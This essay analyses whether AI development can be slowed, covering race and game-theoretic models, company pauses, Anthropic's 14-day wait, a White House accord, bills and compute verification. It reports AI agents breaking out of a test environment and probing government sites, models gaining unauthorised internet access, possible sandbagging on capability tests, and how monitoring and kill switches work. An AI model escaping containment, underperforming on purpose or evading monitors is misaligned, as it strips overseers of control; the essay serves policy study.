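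In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the more general technological completion conjecture, which is that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, even if funders neglect a technology, progress elsewhere will one day make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom writes that the conjecture could be false if a technology is physically possible but too hard to develop however long people try, or if people could develop it but never do.

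The conjecture would be true whether superintelligence arrived in 2028 or in 2500, so it counts against the claim that people can prevent a technology forever, but not against the claim that they can choose when it arrives. Bostrom adds that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, which could be a reason to delay some of them.

Competition can also lead teams to take fewer precautions, even when they all want a safe result. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

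"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between AI teams in which success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Teams cut their precautions until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added danger. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ. If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero once μ reaches e × n.

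The table shows the model's results for μ = 2, where the largest possible capability gap is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

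In this model, more teams and more enmity between them increase the risk of disaster, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does making every team's capability public, because the leading team can then be only as safe as its lead allows. With an enmity level (e) of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

In this model, one winner takes everything and the teams make no agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues mention that agreements might let teams escape the race.

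### Two companies and an agreement

Suppose two AI companies decide every month whether to slow down or race. Each cell gives the first company's payoff and then its rival's, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race together. But whatever its rival does, each company gets one more unit by racing than by slowing down, so both race and get 1 unit each instead of the 3 they would get if both slowed down. OpenAI's safety framework contains similar reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a 2025 revision lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

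Inspectors help when the companies choose repeatedly, because each company can then slow down on condition that the other does. They wouldn't help if the companies chose only once, at the same moment. Suppose the contest has a 10% chance of ending each month for some unrelated reason, so it lasts ten months on average. A company that keeps to the agreement can expect 30 units in total. A company that cheats gets 4 a month until its rival notices, and 1 a month after that.

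| Time before the rival notices | Expected value of cheating | Expected value of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13 | 30 |
| 6 months | 24 | 30 |
| 12 months | 32 | 30 |

In this example, the agreement holds if inspectors can detect cheating within about ten months. They have less time if the contest is likely to end sooner. If it has a 20% chance of ending each month, complying is worth 15 and six months of hidden cheating is worth 16, so inspectors would need to detect cheating in less than six months. Faster AI progress would therefore require faster inspection.

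The example also assumes that the rival can catch up after discovering the cheating. Anthropic thinks the temptation to cheat on a pause would be enormous because a company that secretly kept going might take the lead. If a lead of a few months were decisive, the threat of later punishment would not deter cheating.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, suggests that risk assessments that every company trusts could create a repeated game of this kind. Companies could then reduce risks step by step, although one defector could send them all back to racing.

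In the model which found that information makes a race more dangerous, teams learn how strong their rivals are, not whether they are keeping a promise. Inspection might avoid this danger by checking only compliance. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company was respecting a limit on research compute without revealing how good its models were. Some proposed measures would reveal both compliance and capability. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published the trend in its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, and proposed it as a way of pacing the industry. If every company did the same, each would also learn how close its rivals were.

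### Whether slowing only postpones the threshold

The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks the world could slow AI down if people were frightened enough, but he doubts that this would achieve much. In November 2026 he argued on Noahpinion that if an explosion starts at some level of capability, slower progress will still reach that level. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. In his view, only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he agrees with Vinge that a halt is impossible. He also expects an explosion to outpace alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) immediately, so he doesn't think a few more years of that research beforehand would make the explosion safe.

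The size of the delay depends on how far the pace falls and when the slowdown starts. If the remaining progress would take two years at full speed, it would take four years at half speed and twenty years at a tenth of full speed. Halving the pace now would therefore add two years, but halving it a year from now would add only one.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts had criticised this kind of reasoning four years earlier in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), calling it a bad mental habit to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. She points out that even one year is eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to be spent on something useful. Relations between countries may improve in that time. Public opinion can also change within weeks, as it did in February 2020, so a country that secured a one-year delay might find support for a longer one.

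Others propose more specific uses for the extra time. Sam Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" itself against new capabilities, according to Axios. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz, who reports Christiano's call in *Quickly, There's No Time*, has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027.

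AI Futures Project supposes, for illustration, a 75% chance that AI permanently takes power from people if development goes at full speed. Careful regulation by the United States alone might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. These numbers are guesses, and 40% would still be terrible. But Smith's conclusion holds only if the reduction is close to zero, and he gives little reason to think that safety work done before an explosion would be useless during one.

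His other claim, that nobody could arrange a complete halt, is stronger. The US government could stop its own companies fairly easily. AI Futures Project proposes ordering them to use all their compute to serve customers, which would leave none for training. People could keep using today's models, as 80,000 Hours also points out. But the group estimates that China would catch up in about a year, so a halt by the US alone would gain roughly that much time. An international agreement might gain years or even decades.

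Unless the agreement also covered chips, a long halt would create a new danger. Companies could have far more compute when it ended than when it began, and AI might then advance extremely fast. Since nobody knows where the threshold is, a halt meant to come before it would have to start early, when the evidence of danger was weakest. AI Futures Project wants strong limits by the time AI can fully automate coding, but it worries that by the time people agree AI has reached that point, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

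### Technologies that people held back

Grace argues that people often hold back valuable technologies. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although she thinks both technologies would make a country more competitive and knows of no treaty coordinating this restraint. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium and then adopted guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Grace also lists nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons as examples, though she wonders whether these are just not very useful.

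Her examples also suggest that economic pressure is weaker than Vinge supposed. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

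The precedents differ from AI in important ways. The DNA researchers paused and then carried on under rules, so their case is better evidence that people can control the pace of a technology than that they can give one up. Cloning people would bring little profit or military power for decades, whereas a better AI model can earn money within weeks. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI. A country that lost a race to develop AI might also have reason to fear the winner, which was not true of the race for a strep vaccine.

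Arms control is the closest comparison because it involves rivals who fear each other. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that countries can verify limits on a complex technology, but adds that such systems took decades to build. Inspectors could count missiles, which have one purpose, but the same AI chip can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next.

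Grace also doubts that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. In her example, a side that builds powerful AI loses one unit, a side that builds alone also takes ten units from the other, and each side loses ten units if there is a catastrophe. The best choice then depends on how likely a catastrophe is if anyone builds.

| Chance of catastrophe | Best choice if the rival doesn't build | Best choice if the rival builds |
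|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45–90% | Don't build | Build |
| Above 90% | Don't build | Don't build |

In the middle row, each side would willingly hold back if it were sure the other would too, so both need reassurance rather than a threat of punishment. Grace calls her numbers made up, and the loss from extinction would surely be more than ten times the cost of the research. If that loss were 100 units instead of ten, the middle row would run from 8% to 90%. The typical AI researcher in the surveys she cites puts the risk of extinction at 5–10%, close to the lower end of that range.

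However, the developers would have to agree about the risk. A company that estimates the risk at 1% still prefers to build, and a more worried rival that knows this will build as well. The least worried developer can therefore set the pace for everyone.

In another of Grace's models, one side's safety research can also make the other side's AI safer, which the model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves out. In one example, AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts all its effort into speed. The other side still does best by putting all its effort into safety and certainly losing the race, because half of the benefit of its safety research reaches the rival's AI.

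In 2022 Grace guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown. By July 2026 co-founders and chief scientists at several companies publicly supported a slowdown, but Axios still found a consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone. Convincing leaders seems to be necessary for a slowdown but not sufficient.

### Which driver somebody could slow

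Whether anyone can control the pace also depends on what is driving it. Growth in compute has come mostly from buying more chips, and a developer can slow that growth by buying fewer. Outsiders can also track it. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's stock of chips from the electrical capacity of its data centres, and got a broadly similar answer from press reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. How a company uses its chips is harder to track. Epoch AI couldn't establish whether Google's AI laboratory used even half of Google's chips.

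If one developer buys fewer chips, though, the total in use may not fall, because there are plenty of other customers. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Developers can also rent chips to rivals. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic.

No single developer controls the long-running improvement in computing power per dollar. If every AI company stopped training for two years while chip makers kept improving their products at the recent rate, a dollar would buy about 1.7 times as much computing power at the end as at the start. Slowing this trend would require action by the chip industry or governments, including those of the few countries that Davidson and colleagues identify as essential to the supply chain. The trend is too slow to cause an intelligence explosion by itself, but it makes breaking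 a pause cheaper every year.

A company can halt a software loop by shutting down its research jobs, without anyone else's permission. Proving to outsiders that it has done so is much harder. AI Futures Project suggests giving auditors the same access as a privileged employee. They would check that at least 70% of the company's compute served outside customers and that 25% went to safety research with published results, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The auditors would also have to look for tricks, such as paying another company to generate training data.

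The group instead proposes letting companies use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the newest model has 5.6 times the effective compute of a nine-month-old one. If it grows 80-fold, the factor is 27. The rule would restrict companies only slightly if AI improves slowly but heavily in an explosion, so people who doubt there will be one have less reason to oppose it.

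Limits based directly on capability require a way to measure it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier of AI capability. Companies might also train their models to do badly on capability tests, although AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this.

### Losing track without losing the power to stop

A company that could switch off its systems at any moment might still have little control if its staff couldn't follow what the systems were doing. OpenAI warned of this danger in 2023, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, saying that a burst of self-improvement could outpace people's ability to anticipate what was coming and react to it. Tom Davidson told Transformer that going slowly matters most when the most extreme risks appear.

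Anthropic has already faced a mild form of the problem. By June 2026, its engineers were merging so much code that human review had become a bottleneck. If reviewers could only just keep up before and the amount of code then rose eightfold, after a month they would have a backlog of seven months' work. The company must either slow down to the reviewers' pace or let AI do some of the reviewing.

The ability to stop is of little use to people who don't know that something has gone wrong. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the check is valuable, but it would have missed the other two-thirds.

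Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, argues on his blog Hyperdimensional that fears about self-improvement confuse "weak recursion" with "strong recursion". These terms roughly match the wide and narrow senses of RSI, respectively. Weak recursion is common in the history of technology. For example, smiths used iron tools to make better iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Ball says strong recursion has never happened with any technology.

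Ball accepts METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic but sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people usually specified them. He also points out that companies have greatly increased the compute they use to run their models, so this sort of weak recursion is limited by how much money they can raise. He would require outside evaluators inside the largest companies and supports laws to keep people in control of AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI.

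His employer would benefit from that position, but the distinction is useful because as long as people choose the goals, they can change them or stop. The distinction is less useful for predicting speed, because progress can accelerate without strong recursion, as in the model of partial automation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

The boundary may also be hard to find in practice. Ball wants human control to be real, not just nominal. Suppose an AI system proposes a hundred experiments a day and a researcher approves 99 of them after a glance. On paper, she chose every experiment that was approved, but enforcing the kind of law Ball supports would require some way to tell whether she really did.

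## What happened when developers and governments tried to slow AI

Until 2026, people debating whether to slow AI had to rely on examples from vaccines, missiles and other technologies, because nobody had much experience of slowing AI itself. That year OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work, six technology executives signed an accord with President Trump, and members of Congress proposed several laws.

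### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after its agents broke out of a test environment in July, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time and let some resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones.

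Part of the slowdown came from a threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. On 7 August the company decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have a "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. Work on Astra then needed the strictest security, and many jobs stayed paused until engineers moved them to safer systems. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), so the decision can't have delayed the launch by more than five weeks.

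The second pause was broader but shorter. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause was more than half over when Condon (2026) reported it on 26 September in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

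OpenAI's rivals didn't join either of its pauses. In August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 22 September, two days into the second pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, and neither covered all of OpenAI's research. The new safeguards may slow the company more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the model use it covers. If that applied to all of its research compute, the same chips would do 17% less work. Under Greenblatt's rule that research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.45, research would be about 8% slower, equivalent to losing 29 days a year. The true figure is probably lower, because the monitoring covers only part of what the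 chips do.

OpenAI has also made its research jobs easier to stop. Every job now needs an ID from a central system called Control Room (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). The software that runs a model checks the ID before the model produces any output. If a monitoring system decides to stop a job, Control Room cancels its ID, and the output ends within 35 seconds. The delay comes from storing permissions for a short time instead of checking each one afresh. If Control Room breaks down, the models produce nothing until it works again.

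OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. Each model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI can clearly stop its own work, but it is harder to stay stopped while competitors continue.

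### What "pacing the frontier" means

In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing AI down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and the July breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

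Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
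2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow AI development. Amodei also wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. A company could therefore support "pacing the frontier" without changing its schedule.

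That may explain why so many agreed with him. The day before the essay appeared, Siddiqui reported that Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. Altman now said that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would do little about a feedback loop inside the companies.

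OpenAI later signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but writes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives evaluators the full access an employee would have, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect. METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic had the same problem.

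### Why the White House didn't slow AI

President Trump rejected a slowdown in late September, telling reporters after he met President Xi Jinping of China that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. He argued that America was well ahead of China and should stay there. A few days later he said that the contest would have one winner and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, who would buy fewer if they slowed down.

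Both men nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: technical controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an independent external evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The accord is voluntary, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method.

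None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord extended Amodei's first step to companies that might not have taken it alone, but omitted the part of his second step that would have slowed them. People can sign an agreement about checking AI even if they disagree about its pace.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that the company had moved staff to security work and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also paused the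 general release of new frontier models and postponed its own staff's full use of one model.

Keeping a model from the company's own researchers slows the feedback loop, but delaying its release does little if they are already using it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before over a period that included those months.

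A six-week delay is small compared with that acceleration. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks of the year and worked at 1.9 times its old pace for the rest, its average pace would still have been about 1.7 times the old one. To get back to the old pace, it would have had to stop for nearly 25 weeks. In fact, it delayed only the pretraining of one model, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 during the same month.

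Tech Trenches, a blog hostile to Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The blog accepts that the delay probably happened, because Anthropic also reported it to investors in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

Anthropic's other new rule directly targets the feedback loop. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

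Under a required wait, the model doing the research is always at least as old as the wait is long. The table shows how much more effective compute the newest model could have than the model doing the research, at two rates of growth. It also shows how many times a year a new model could help build its successor if training took no time. The last row shows the nine-month rule that AI Futures Project proposed.

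| Required wait | Gap at 10-fold growth a year | Gap at 80-fold growth a year | Most generations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 26 |
| 60 days | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 6 |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 2.9 times | 4 |
| 9 months | 5.6 times | 27 times | 1.3 |

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the company to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85. The comparison is about right if each generation of models takes eight months to develop, since two more weeks would lengthen the cycle by 6%. If a generation took only a month, the same wait would cut the speed of development by nearly a third, and a 90-day wait would cut it by three-quarters. These figures are upper limits, because the previous model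 can continue the research during the wait.

The wait therefore has little effect now but would have much more if development cycles became very short. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which fits Ord's result about fixed delays. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and could drop it just when it started to hurt the company.

### Thresholds for automated research

Long before these improvised delays, companies had written policies on when they would slow down. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that these policies tend to share, including a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the company has safeguards for them. The policies differ on what level of automated AI R&D capability counts as dangerous.

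The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for a model's ability to contribute to AI research. A model reaches "high" when it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, measured against how the researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model more strongly against theft. A model reaches "critical" when it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

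A fivefold speed-up is a long way off. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers would have to become about 19 times as productive to achieve it if compute stayed the same. METR's figures imply that AI has made Anthropic's researchers about 2.4 times as productive.

Anthropic's early warning comes sooner, when AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it may soon meet this threshold, and METR thinks it may already have done so. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the first AI R&D threshold required better security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals, but it did not require a halt.

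Two companies with the same model could therefore disagree about whether it was time to act. Each also measures its own progress and can rewrite its policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical.

OpenAI has since put more weight on evidence about each training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This documentation is modelled on the safety cases that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power to argue in detail, from evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make its own safety cases as rigorous as those. One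 advantage over a threshold for research speed is that nobody has to decide whether a speed-up is 1.97 or 2 before companies must show evidence.

Both companies now want thresholds that apply to everyone. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity.

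Perplexity is a poor measure for this purpose. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses the gains from letting a model reason step by step. It adds that OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits. Amodei's version would block the training or use of any model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, but he doesn't say where the thresholds should be. The companies agree on the form of a limit, but whether it would slow anyone depends on where it is set.

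### Bills and lawsuits

Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everybody. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law he proposes would let regulators stop a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. The power over internal use matters most for an intelligence explosion. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports two objections from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He objects that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would hold these powers, and he thinks such rules would let the biggest companies shut out newcomers.

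Several AI bills were before Congress or being drafted as of 4 December, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it would do about pace |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
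| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Allow dangerous models to be blocked, without binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and place its evaluators inside companies |

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of progress. The MONITOR Act's approval rule covers releases, not a company's own research. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would rise more than thirtyfold in those 18 months. The AI Futures forecasters expect AI to be able to replace a company's whole research staff before mid-2028.

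Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. According to an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill's definitions are broad enough to outlaw some of today's AI. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Lawmakers would have to specify whether that ban used the broad or the narrow sense of the term.

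Courts could act without waiting for Congress. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal. They are using California's laws on unfair business practices to ask the court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. California's attorney general has separately sued OpenAI over what he describes as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. An order against the five companies would cover most of the leading American AI developers, which no voluntary measure has done, but it would have no force in China.

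### Checking compliance across borders

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A halt longer than that lead would need China's agreement and a way to verify that both sides complied.

Pretraining is the easiest stage to check. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that pretraining uses so much compute and energy that regulators can see which companies are scaling up by tracking both. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a more detailed method. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and developers would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would check the fingerprints from a sample of chips against those records. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

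Inspectors don't need a large sample. If a hidden training run uses 1% of a country's registered chips, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run. If it uses 0.1%, they need to examine about 3,000. Sampling fails if the chips aren't on the register, so tracking sales matters more than sampling.

A limit on total training compute would leave much of a software explosion unrestricted. Fingerprints can show that a chip took part in a training run, but not whether a model has been looking for better algorithms. To enforce even the 14-day wait, an inspector would have to know which model worked on which project. Control Room might help, because every research job at OpenAI has an ID and every job in which a model works as an agent must have an approved safety case. Evaluators could compare the list of jobs with the rules. But OpenAI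 built the system to stop its models, not to prove anything to outsiders, and a rival would still have to trust that the list was complete.

Governments have done very little together to slow AI. Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information about the dangers of AI, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents. The hotline may prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but neither country can use it to check whether the other is training a larger model.

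Amodei also supports tighter controls on chip exports to China and limits on its remote use of foreign data centres. Unlike inspections, these measures would slow Chinese developers without needing their consent. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills he backs, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. This requirement is meant to catch smugglers, but it would also provide part of what inspectors would need.

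### Slowing together

The attempts to slow AI in 2026 lacked elements of a scheme that Alaga and Schuett had proposed earlier in *Coordinated pausing*. Under the scheme, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and tell its competitors, who would pause similar work too. They would resume once they understood the danger and had adequate safeguards.

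OpenAI nearly carried out its part of this scheme in August, when it found a capability that might be critical, paused some training, improved its safeguards and resumed work. One company's discovery was also supposed to make the others stop, and that part of the scheme failed. The rest of the industry had plenty of information about the July breach, and Meta, Google and Anthropic had all seen their own models get into outside companies' systems, but none of them paused in response. Anthropic's delay, months later, was unrelated to any incident.

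OpenAI lost at most 25 days and was still among the leaders afterwards, so it seems a company can stop briefly without falling far behind, even in a close race. A company that slows alone for longer could lose its place. Anthropic would have had to stay idle for about half a year to cancel out one year's acceleration, which is longer than one American company's usual lead over another. Its actual delay was a quarter as long, affected only one kind of training, and came in the weeks around a record stock-market listing that depended on continued growth.

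Nobody has tried a joint slowdown. The employees' letter, the accord and the November exchange of essays committed no company to a slower pace, so the year provides no evidence that a joint slowdown would collapse. It does provide some evidence that agreement among leaders isn't enough to start one. By the end of November, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for common limits and said that acting alone put them at a disadvantage, but they still had no shared measure of progress, no agreed threshold and no one to enforce it.
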